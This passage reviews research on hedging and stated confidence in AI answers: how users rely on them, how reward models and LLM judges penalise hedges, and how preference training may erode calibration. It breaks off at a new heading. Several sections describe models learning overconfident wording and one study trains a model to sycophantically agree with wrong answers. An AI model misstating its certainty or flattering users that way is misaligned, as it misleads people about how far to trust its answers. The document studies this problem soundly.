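How people hear a hedge may also depend on how often speakers of their language use one. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in Zhou and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw only the beginning of the AI's reply and chose whether to rely on it.

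Participants relied on strengtheners 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the 89% that Zhou and colleagues found, but the two studies used different phrases and participants, so the difference doesn't show that people have become more wary of AI. Participants relied on plain answers even more than on strengtheners, which fits Teigen and Juanchich's finding that "I am certain" can make a statement of fact less convincing.

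The clearest difference was that the same people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. Linguists have long observed that Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, and the models also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to express its certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were hedges.

A listener who expects everyone to hedge learns little from a hedge. By the same reasoning, strengtheners should stand out more in Japanese, and participants did also rely on them more. Training a model to hedge more often could therefore weaken the effect of each hedge if users come to expect hedging from it.

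Rathi and colleagues combined people's reliance with the models' errors:

overreliance risk = share of strengthened answers people rely on × share of strengthened answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this gives 0.66 × 11.3% = 7.5% in English and 0.79 × 14.9% = 11.7% in Japanese. The measure covers only answers with a strengthener and doesn't account for how common those answers are. If a model uses few strengtheners in Japanese, people using it in Japanese could still rely on fewer confident mistakes overall than people using it in English.

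### Putting the hedge on the wrong answers

A hedge helps only if it appears on answers that are likely to be wrong, so a model needs a way to identify those answers. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

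When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the models', and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording that conveys a model's internal confidence can therefore help users, but only to the extent that this confidence tracks whether the model's answers are right.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when it tracks the truth poorly. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 which of 24 pieces to place. The person couldn't see the pieces, so an instruction such as "the pink spiral piece" might fit two of them.

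The researchers showed the recordings to 210 people in the UK, split into five groups of 41 to 43. For each of the AI's moves, participants estimated the chance that it had chosen the right piece, rated how confident it sounded and said whether they would accept the move or intervene. The AI had chosen the right piece 36% of the time.

One group saw the AI's original messages, which were often vague. A second group saw the messages with a precise description of the chosen piece added. Two more groups saw these fuller messages with hedges. For one, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged wherever the AI's own estimate suggested doubt. The fifth group saw the original messages and the puzzle board.

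For the AI's own estimate, the researchers separately asked the model to give each piece a probability *p* of being the right one. They then calculated the entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

They added a hedge when the entropy was above 1.34. Dividing the model's probability equally among four pieces would produce a hedge (ln 4 = 1.39), but dividing it equally among three would not (ln 3 = 1.10).

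The table's last column combines the two acceptance rates to show how often participants would make the right decision when 36% of moves are right. A right decision means accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

| What participants saw | Estimated chance that the AI was right | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% | 78% | 42% |
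| Description added | 67% | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges only on wrong moves | 56% | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own estimate | 62% | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 54% | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Participants who saw the original messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped, because they could compare it with the instruction, but it didn't make the AI sound less confident. Adding hedges only to wrong moves helped further, and participants did about as well as those who could see the board. Acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% with the description alone to 34% with the hedges added, a significant drop even after correction for multiple comparisons.

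Hedges based on the AI's own estimate didn't have this benefit. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, placing the hedges at random would have worked almost as well. Acceptance of the wrong moves they marked fell from 57% to 41%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

These hedges also appeared on 13 right moves, and acceptance of those moves dropped from 87% to 49%, though the researchers report no significance test for that drop. Across all right moves, acceptance dropped by 18 points, which was not quite significant (*p* = 0.09). The evidence that well-placed hedges are better than poorly placed ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that poorly placed hedges are worse than none.

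The harm would probably be greater with a more accurate AI, because participants would have more right answers to doubt. If the acceptance rates in the table also held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, participants would make the right decision 75% of the time with the description alone and 59% of the time with the AI's own hedges. However, the participants were judging recordings, and their decisions had no effect on the game.

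Kim and colleagues reported that hedges improved accuracy, although Poelitz and colleagues cite the study as a case where hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. Either outcome is possible, depending on which answers are hedged.

### Showing uncertainty in parts of an answer

A long answer may mix claims that are almost certainly right with doubtful ones, so a single hedge at the start does little to help readers tell them apart. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong.

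A quarter of the participants saw only the answers, and another quarter also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer. Of the rest, some saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding whether to accept an answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Followed a link | Searched the web |
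|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 56% | 34% |
| Each step | 67% | 32% | 25% |
| Each word | 73% | No significant change | No significant change |
| The whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change |

More detail didn't make people more careful. Highlighted words led participants to agree with the AI more often, and scores for each step led them to check less, perhaps because the diagram seemed thorough enough to replace outside checking. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an unsure human advisor made people more willing to pay for feedback.

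None of the displays significantly changed how often participants gave the right answer. The AI's uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help, and even participants who searched carefully sometimes reached the wrong conclusion. The displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty and different graphics to show it, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. A diagram with scores is very different from a written hedge.

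People may need help deciding what to check, as well as a warning that something is uncertain. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that picks out the passages most in need of checking, explains the concern and suggests what to do. Eighteen people used both this tool and a display that showed only confidence cues, and they checked answers more efficiently and directed their effort better with the tool.

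### When a useful hedge lowers the rating

These experiments mostly measure whether people rely on an answer, not whether they think it is good. Someone who looks up a capital city after reading "I'm not sure" may be grateful for the warning. Zhou and colleagues separately examined raters' choices in public preference datasets, but participants in their Marvin experiments never rated the quality of an answer.

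When researchers measured both agreement with an AI and confidence in it, one could change without the other. In Villavicencio and colleagues' study, highlighting words raised participants' agreement with the AI but not their confidence in it. A score for the whole answer didn't significantly lower that confidence (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6 without a score). Gaertig and Simmons's work would predict this for uncertainty expressed as a number, although a small drop could easily go undetected in a group of 48 people. Rathi and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust.

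The puzzle experiment gives the clearest example of a useful hedge that lowered a rating. On the wrong moves that the researchers marked, the hedge reduced participants' average estimate of the chance that the AI was right from 63% to 46%, although the move and the description stayed the same. If a developer had used these estimates as a reward, the model would have lost an average of 17 points for hedging, even though the hedge was always justified.

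Participants in that experiment estimated whether a piece was right. They didn't rate the quality of the message or see the two versions side by side. A rater who thinks the AI has probably made a mistake could still prefer the message that says so, but one who wants only the answer most likely to be right would choose the unhedged version.

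## Whether raters and reward models mark down hedged answers

A lower score for a hedged answer isn't always a mistake. If an answer is right, the plain version serves readers better, because it doesn't send them off to check something that needed no checking. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose the following order, from best to worst, for a reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones:

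1. A right answer stated directly
2. A right answer with a hedge
3. A wrong answer with a hedge
4. A wrong answer stated directly

Some penalty for hedging a right answer is therefore legitimate. The penalty becomes a bias if a direct wrong answer scores higher than the same answer with a hedge, or higher than a hedged right answer.

A scorer who doesn't know whether an answer is right can average over the two possibilities. Suppose a direct right answer deserves 3 points, a hedged right answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a direct wrong answer 0, and the scorer thinks the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The direct version then deserves 3*p* points on average, and the hedged version 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The direct version deserves more only if *p* is above 0.5. With these points, a scorer who marks down every hedge ranks the two versions correctly only when the answer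 is probably right.

### Raters' choices in early preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against hedges by counting hedges and strengtheners in texts that raters had chosen and rejected. The texts came from four public datasets that developers had used to train an early reward model. Two of the datasets were from OpenAI and one was from Anthropic. The fourth is described as synthetic in its title, so its preferences may not reflect human judgment at all.

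| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Both differences were statistically significant but tiny. In 10,000 pairs, 447 chosen texts and 502 rejected ones would contain a hedge, so raters chose the hedged texts 47% of the time. If the hedge were the only difference between the texts, the Bradley–Terry formula would give a hedge penalty of 0.12.

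Raters didn't favour strengtheners either. They chose texts that contained one 48% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types of wording in pairs, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with a strengthener. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with a strengthener.

The data from Zhou and colleagues can't establish their conclusion that raters are biased against uncertainty, because the two texts in a pair differ in more than their hedges, and hedged answers may be worse. In the same paper, the researchers asked nine language models to express their certainty while answering exam questions. The models were right in 32% of their hedged answers and 53% of their answers with a strengthener.

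More recent models' hedged answers are also wrong more often, even when the models aren't asked to express certainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), two models were right in 28% and 30% of the answers that used words such as "not sure" or "possibly", compared with 59% and 61% of the answers that didn't.

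A rough calculation shows how much of the gap in the audit this could explain. Take the error rates from *Wrong with Confidence* and imagine raters who pay no attention to hedges. If these raters recognise which answers are right a share *k* of the time and otherwise toss a coin, then:

share choosing the unhedged answer = 0.5 + *k* × (0.640 − 0.402) / 2

Raters who always knew the truth would choose the unhedged answer 62% of the time. To reproduce the audit's 53%, they would need to know the truth only about a quarter of the time. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study knew it between 14% and 37% of the time before the models were trained to please them. The error rates come from newer models and a different kind of text, so the match proves nothing about the old datasets. But raters could produce a gap this small without disliking hedged answers.

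Raters may also have given less thought to accuracy than this calculation assumes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that factual errors had relatively little weight in raters' overall scores.

### Early tests of reward models

Researchers can give a reward model any text they like, so they can hold the answer constant, which isn't possible in an audit of existing choices. Zhou and colleagues tested a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project that was trained on the four datasets. They gave it 183 questions about capital cities, each followed by an opening such as "I think it's", and averaged the scores for each kind of wording.

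| Opening words | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 0.82 |
| Hedge | −1.86 |

The gap between plain and hedged openings is 5.89, about 50 times the 0.12 penalty that the raters' choices suggest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large would mean raters choose the plain version more than 99% of the time.

However, the replies stopped before naming a city. The reward model was trained on complete texts, so its scores for these fragments may not apply to real answers. The strengtheners also scored far below the plain openings, so the model wasn't simply rewarding confidence.

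Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of complete answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models in which one answer in each pair is labelled as better. They made two copies of an answer and added a line to each stating the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, which an instruction before the question explained. One copy got a random number from 7 to 10, and the other a random number from 0 to 3.

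The researchers scored these copies with a conventional reward model and with a language model trained by direct preference optimization. That method trains a model on raters' choices without a separate reward model, but the trained model can still score answers. Both models consistently gave the higher score to the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the better answer got a low number and the worse one a high number, the models scored the worse answer higher much more often than before.

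Favouring high confidence fits Fein and colleagues' order when the answers are the better ones, but not when they are the worse ones and are wrong. An answer can also lose a comparison because of its length or tone, though. Fein and colleagues also point out that some reward models favour particular numbers on such scales, so a preference for 8 over 2 could have a little to do with the digits themselves.

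### The same answer with and without a hedge

Fein and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used about 27,000 questions with known right and wrong answers, taken from four benchmarks covering school mathematics, exams in 57 subjects, general knowledge and reasoning puzzles. The direct version of each answer began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

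They tested five reward models that anyone can download. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues used. The other four were much newer and among the best available, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The first two columns of figures in the table are simple averages over the four benchmarks.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat direct wrong answer | Hedged right answer beat direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer was hedged |
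|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion parameters | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion parameters | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

Both kinds of bias appear. A model that followed the order would score close to 100% in the first column, but all five models usually scored the direct wrong answer higher. Hedging the right answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and three of the five models ranked a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not.

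The OpenAssistant model lost the least accuracy, but it had little to lose because it did no better than chance on the mathematics questions even when the answers were unhedged. Its results also suggest that the fragments in Zhou and colleagues' test exaggerated how much it marked down hedged answers. With complete answers, it scored the direct version of a right answer above the hedged version between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark and on whether it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly.

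The questions a model got wrong provide a further test. If a reward model ranks a right answer below a wrong one, it has in effect treated the right answer as wrong, and by the order above it should score the hedged version higher. On these questions, the three Skywork models still scored the direct version higher between 79% and 100% of the time, so the penalty for hedging was nearly as strong as on the questions they got right.

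The AllenAI model was an exception on PlausibleQA, the general-knowledge benchmark. It favoured the direct version of the right answer 85% of the time on questions it ranked correctly, but only 24% of the time on those it got wrong. It also ranked hedged wrong answers above direct wrong ones 63% of the time, while no model did so more than half the time on any other benchmark. On the mathematics questions, the AllenAI model did so only 6% of the time. A reward model can evidently treat hedges sensibly on one kind of question and not on another.

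Fein and colleagues also repeated Leng and colleagues' test with the words "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers. For each right answer, they recorded which confidence label earned the highest reward and whether the reward model ranked that answer first. The two should correlate in a model that follows the order of the labels. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of the five models, 0.07 for the smallest Skywork model and practically zero for the OpenAssistant model.

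These results cover short answers that begin with a single hedge and respond to questions with one right answer. The penalty might be smaller for an open-ended question, such as one about a career decision, because a reader would expect some doubt. The researchers also tested only public reward models, so the penalty in the private ones that large AI companies use could be larger or smaller.

### How a reward model could acquire the penalty

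A reward model's penalty for hedging doesn't prove that raters have the same bias. Reward models learn from raters' choices, but one could learn this penalty from raters who don't care about hedges. If hedged answers in the training data are wrong more often, and raters reject some of them for being wrong, hedges will predict rejection. Spotting "I'm not sure" is easier for a small program than checking facts, so the reward model may come to rely on the wording and mark down hedged answers even when they are right.

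Even small, infrequent errors can have this effect because the reward model is trained on many thousands of pairs. This could help explain why a reward model strongly penalizes hedging even though raters chose hedged texts 47% of the time in its training data.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) hints that the training data determine how a reward model treats hedges. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs of answers in which the better answer happened to contain more hedges. On other pairs, the correlation between the model's preference for one answer and the difference in the number of hedges rose from 0.07 before this training to 0.26 after it. The model had therefore become more favourable to hedges. The better answers were also longer and often contained an exclamation mark, so hedging may not have caused the whole change.

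To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the same raters to compare answers that are identical except for a hedge. Without such data, the measured bias of reward models is weak evidence of bias in the people whose choices trained them.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, either to produce training data or to compare finished models. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether hedges affect these models' judgments. The researchers took 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions and wrote two versions of each, one with a common hedge and one with a common strengthener. They gave five language models the question, the answer and a reference answer, and asked whether the answer was correct.

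In a second task, with 823 sets of answers, the judges saw a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction and had to pick the correct one. The table shows how often each judge accepted GPT-4's correct answers in the first task and picked the correct response in the second.

| Judge | Accepted plain answer | Accepted with strengthener | Accepted with hedge | Picked right response, both plain | Picked right response, only that one hedged |
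|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 90% | 48% | 77% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% | 77% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 87% | 89% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% | 93% | 88% |

GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more right answers when they contained a hedge, but in the second task it marked down hedged answers like the other models. GPT-4o's results are the most surprising, because it was given the reference answer and still rejected many right answers when they contained a hedge. It may have treated an opening such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as a failure to answer, even though the task asked only about correctness.

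Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo also rejected more wrong answers when they were hedged. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 47% of GPT-4's plain wrong answers and 87% of the hedged ones. The hedge made the judge more likely to call any answer incorrect, so the higher rate does not show that it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The effect is large enough to reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's responses beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 59% of the time, but only 23% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a hedge penalty of about 1.6.

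These judges are all old now, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to wording. But *Style over Substance?* (2026) found a consistent penalty for hedging when language models reviewed scientific papers. The researchers rewrote papers in a confident style, then added hedges while leaving the strengtheners in place. The added hedges lowered the review scores, but adding strengtheners to a cautious version didn't reliably raise them.

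Better instructions may help. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which describes a method for producing preference data, includes a prompt for judging whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. Under its instructions, an answer without any hedge counts as confident, and an answer that contains mistakes gets credit if it says precisely where they might be. This comes close to Fein and colleagues' order, but a judge can follow that order only when it recognises the mistake. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, some other prompts reduced the judges' bias, but none removed it.

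### People who score the same answer

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared people's quality ratings of the same AI answer with and without a hedge. The closest evidence comes from studies in which people answered slightly different questions.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* included a small check with nine people in three groups of three. Each person judged 100 answers, which were plain for one group, had strengtheners for another and had hedges for the third. They agreed with the correct verdict 87.3% of the time for plain answers, 87.3% with strengtheners and 87.0% with hedges. The 0.3-point difference is one judgment out of 300.

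The researchers conclude that people, unlike language models, don't penalize answers for hedging, but this holds for people who were asked to compare an answer with a reference and say whether it was correct. Raters who produce training data often have no reference answer, and they choose the response they consider better overall, so they can accept that a hedged answer is correct and still like it less.

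In Kim and colleagues' study of medical answers, first-person hedges reduced people's confidence in the answers but did not change their judgments of honesty and competence, according to the summary in *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026). If raters score competence, a hedge might therefore lower their ratings less than its effect on reliance suggests.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers randomly gave explanations a hedged, neutral or confident tone, whether or not the explanations contained an error. This design could isolate the effect of tone on people's judgments, but the neutral versions contained words such as "likely" and "suggests", so the study lacks a plain answer for comparison.

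Despite this gap in the evidence, some writers treat human raters' bias against hedging as established. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training on human feedback makes models indifferent to truth. The argument depends on raters penalising answers that admit uncertainty, but the essay presents no data of its own on raters' choices. It cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies. Such replies differ in length, warmth and much else besides hedging.

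DeVilling also groups hedged answers with refusals and replies of "I don't know". Raters have an obvious reason to mark down a reply that contains no answer, even if they don't mind doubt. But a hedged reply such as "I'm not sure, but it's about 170 km" does contain an answer. A preference for answers over refusals would push a model towards guessing, but it wouldn't stop the model from saying it was guessing.

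### How the three views compare with the results

The confidence heuristic correctly predicts the penalty for hedges, but it wrongly predicts that answers with strengtheners will score higher than plain answers. Answers with strengtheners scored lower in the preference datasets, in the early reward model and with most of the language-model judges. Rathi and colleagues' participants likewise relied on them less than on plain answers. The heuristic does better with stated confidence scores, where answers with a high score beat those with a low one.

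Teigen and Juanchich found that a plain answer can sound surer than one with "I'm certain". A defender of the heuristic could reply that it concerns how sure an answer sounds to the reader, whatever words the answer contains.

The calibration view predicts that a hedge should raise the score of an answer that the scorer recognises as wrong. Reward models mostly lowered the score instead, except for the AllenAI model on general-knowledge questions. The view may still hold for people, who can connect an error with how confidently it was stated in a way that reward models may never have learned. Nobody has tested this by measuring how human raters score a wrong answer, with and without a hedge, after they discover the error.

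Gaertig and Simmons's view makes the most specific prediction, that the penalty depends on the form of the hedge. Fein and colleagues' wording, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", refers twice to the speaker's own doubt, so it should do especially badly. The same answer with a percentage or a range should lose little or nothing. None of these tests of reward models and judges compared the two. Leng and colleagues did use numbers, but they compared high with low confidence in otherwise identical answers, which can't show whether an honest "70%" would score below a plain answer.

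## What a penalty on hedging does to a model's calibration

If the reward models that AI companies use penalize hedges as the public ones do, training will make hedges rarer. This needn't harm a model's calibration, because the model might lose only the hedges on answers that were probably right. Whether it also loses the useful ones depends on how much a hedge lowers an answer's score, how much it reduces the penalty for a wrong answer, and how often raters notice errors.

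### A simple payoff model

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A rater reads an answer that has probability *p* of being right. If the answer is wrong, the rater notices with probability *d*. The rater never mistakes a right answer for a wrong one. If the rater notices an error, a hedge reduces the penalty by *m* points. Otherwise, the rater deducts *h* points for a hedge.

The chance that the rater notices an error is therefore (1 − *p*)*d*. The hedge gains *m* points when that happens and costs *h* points when it doesn't:

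average gain from hedging = (1 − *p*)*d* × *m* − (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*) × *h*

This is above zero, so that hedging pays, only if:

(1 − *p*)*d* > *h* / (*h* + *m*)

If *h* is 0.2 and *m* is 1, the threshold is 0.2/1.2, or 0.167. When raters notice every error, hedging raises the expected score for answers with less than an 83% chance of being right. When they notice one error in five, it does so only for answers with less than a 17% chance. When they notice one in ten, hedging never raises the expected score, because even an answer certain to be wrong will look right nine times in ten.

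The table applies this to a model that knows exactly how likely each of its answers is to be right and always uses the wording that earns more. Of its 100 answers, 50 have a 95% chance of being right, 30 have a 60% chance and 20 have a 10% chance.

| Errors that raters notice | Answers with a hedge | Plain answers that are right | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 95% | 8% |
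| One in five | 20 | 82% | 45% |
| One in ten | 0 | 68% | 100% |

The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, and only its wording differs. Someone who takes an unhedged answer as a sign of confidence will do well if raters noticed every error during training, but badly if they noticed only one in ten.

A real model has only a rough idea of which of its answers are right. If it had no idea at all, whether hedging raises its score would depend on its average accuracy. A model that is right 85% of the time would then score higher by never hedging, even with raters who notice every error, because its error rate of 0.15 is below the 0.167 threshold for hedging.

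Raters also suspect some answers that are right. If they suspect 20% of them, even an answer that is certain to be right will look wrong often enough that the model gets more reward by hedging, so it will do best to hedge everything. Training favours selective hedging only if the threshold for hedging lies between the share of right answers that raters suspect and the share of wrong answers that they catch. Raters who mostly guess suspect right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate, so they are likely to teach a model to hedge always or never.

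### What changes the threshold

The penalty *h* depends on the wording. Gaertig and Simmons's results suggest that "I'm not sure" carries a large penalty and a percentage or range carries a small one. If *h* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, hedging is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 80%, even if raters notice only one error in ten. In this model, lowering the penalty through wording therefore helps almost as much as having raters who catch every error.

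That assumes a percentage softens the penalty for an error as much as "I'm not sure" does, which may not be true. If raters prefer answers with a percentage, *h* is negative, and a model will get a higher reward by adding one to every answer. Raters would then have to penalize wrong percentages for the model to learn accurate ones.

For reward models, the more serious problem may be *m*. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the three Skywork models usually marked down a hedge even on answers they treated as wrong. In that case *m* is negative, and hedging never raises the expected reward, however likely the answer is to be wrong.

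Estimates of how often Wen and colleagues' evaluators knew the truth can stand in for *d*. Suppose *h* is 0.2 and *m* is 1. At the 14% estimated for one group of reading judgments, hedging is never the better choice. At the other group's 18%, it is better only when the chance of being right is below 7%, and at the programmers' 37%, only when that chance is below 55%. After the models' training, the estimates were all 9% or lower, so hedging would never be better. So if training also makes errors harder to spot, the reason to hedge weakens as training continues.

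A hedge can also affect *d* by prompting people to check, as unsure advisors did in Sah and colleagues' experiment. Suppose raters notice 53% of errors in hedged answers and 35% in plain ones, the same as the shares of participants who bought feedback in that experiment. Suppose also that a noticed error loses the model 2 points in a plain answer and 1 point in a hedged one. Hedging then raises the model's expected reward only when its chance of being right is below 28%. If raters noticed 35% of errors in both kinds of answer, that threshold would be 52%. A good hedge should prompt extra checking, but here the extra checking lowers the model's reward.

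### Advisors who compete for customers

People who sell advice face similar incentives. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, ran experiments in which advisors earned more when customers bought their advice. In one study the advisors competed with each other, and in another each advisor dealt with a single customer. Advisors were overconfident in both studies, which helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even in a further study where some advisors were better than others.

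The 2009 Crossing Wall Street blog post *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reproduces a *New Scientist* report on what seems to be the same research. In each of eight rounds, customers guessed people's weights from photographs and bought advice from one of four advisors. They could see how confident each advisor was, but not the advisor's guess. The more confident advisors found more buyers from the start, and advisors gave increasingly precise answers as the game went on. This trend disappeared when customers could only take or leave a single advisor's advice.

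In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisors who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. In terms of the payoff model, advisors gained less from having been modest when they were wrong than they lost from being modest the rest of the time.

A rater comparing two answers is more like a customer with several advisors than a customer with one. If the answers are otherwise alike, a slight difference in how sure they sound may decide the choice. But raters read both answers before choosing, while Moore's customers bought advice without seeing it, so confidence should matter less to raters.

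Payoffs may not fully explain overconfidence even in people. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) asked 216 people to predict whether each of ten stocks would end up above or below a given price and to state how likely they were to be right. Some kept their predictions private. Others acted as advisors and earned a raffle ticket for a $50 bonus whenever a partner chose to see their prediction.

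The partner was really a program that Van Zant had based on other participants' choices and designed to penalize overconfidence. After the first round, each extra percentage point of confidence in a wrong prediction cut the advisor's odds of being hired next time by 5%, while extra confidence in a correct prediction did not raise those odds.

Participants were 81% confident on average and right 53% of the time. Advisors were more overconfident than people who kept their predictions private, and this was still true in the tenth round. After a mistake, only the people who kept their predictions private became less overconfident. An advisor who stated the advisors' average confidence of 82% could have raised the chance of being hired by 11% by stating about 68% instead.

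Van Zant concludes that advisors exaggerate to look competent and keep doing so even when it hurts them. It became unclear whether advisors were still more overconfident than the others only when overconfidence was strongly linked to rejection.

This complicates the comparison with language models. Van Zant's advisors brought habits from years of dealing with people and got only ten rounds of noisy feedback, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model over many scored answers. A model's wording should therefore follow the reward more closely than an advisor's does. A badly designed reward would then do more harm, but correcting the reward could also work better on models than it did on the advisors.

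### Calibration before and after preference training

The best-known evidence that training can damage calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a model that has since been replaced. OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, the stage that includes training on raters' judgments. It measured confidence by the probability the model gave to an answer option, not by how sure the model said it was.

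A common way to summarise such results is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

expected calibration error = Σ (group's share of all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For GPT-4, this error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, or from less than 1 percentage point to about 7.

A reward for being right could explain that increase even if raters don't mind hedges, because it can make a model's probabilities too extreme. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives option A a 60% chance and option B a 40% chance, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. A is right more often, so it earns more reward on average, say 0.2 more. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of drift from the original model, training to the optimum multiplies the odds by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The model now gives A a 92% chance, but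 A is still right only 60% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison is closer to the question because they looked at wording. They compared three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 family: one with no further training, one trained on examples of good answers, and one trained on raters' judgments. They also compared versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 before and after such training. They prompted each model for answers to exam questions, along with an expression of certainty. The models trained on raters' judgments produced more strengtheners than hedges, while the earlier versions did the opposite.

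This can be reconciled with the finding that raters and an early reward model scored strengtheners below plain answers, because the prompts asked for an expression of certainty, which made a plain answer less of an option. The reward model scored strengtheners 2.68 points higher than hedges. A penalty on hedges could therefore produce more strengtheners when a user asks how sure the model is, and more plain answers otherwise.

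Only six of the nine deployed models that Zhou and colleagues tested used significantly more strengtheners than hedges. Claude 2 was more balanced, and two smaller models, Claude Instant and the smallest LLaMA-2, used more hedges. The before-and-after comparison also counted phrases without checking whether the answers warranted them. A model that dropped only its needless hedges would show the same change in wording and be better calibrated.

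A more recent experiment controlled the reward directly, with weak results. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to agree with wrong answers suggested in the prompt. The model gained 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 point for contradicting, and gained up to 0.5 points more for words that expressed certainty. For comparison, Sahoo trained another copy on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The table shows the results on 1,000 exam questions.

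| Model | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 0.103 | 54.9% |

Despite the paper's title, the calibration error was only 0.006 higher than the original model's, a difference chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.38). Sahoo then fitted a correction to each model's probabilities using 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. The error of the model trained to agree fell to 0.042, slightly worse than the 0.037 of the model trained on correct answers but better than the original model's 0.060.

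The training may have been too short to show more. Before it began, Qwen3-8B corrected the suggested answer in two of the three prompts that Sahoo sampled, the opposite of what the reward encouraged. Sahoo also describes the model as instruction-tuned, so it had already had some training after pretraining.

Even a large effect would have been weak evidence about hedges, because the reward included 0.2 points for hedging as well as the bonus for certainty, and Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer letters instead of the wording. An experiment on the hedge penalty would have to change only the reward for hedges and then record which answers still contained them.

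### How often current models hedge their mistakes

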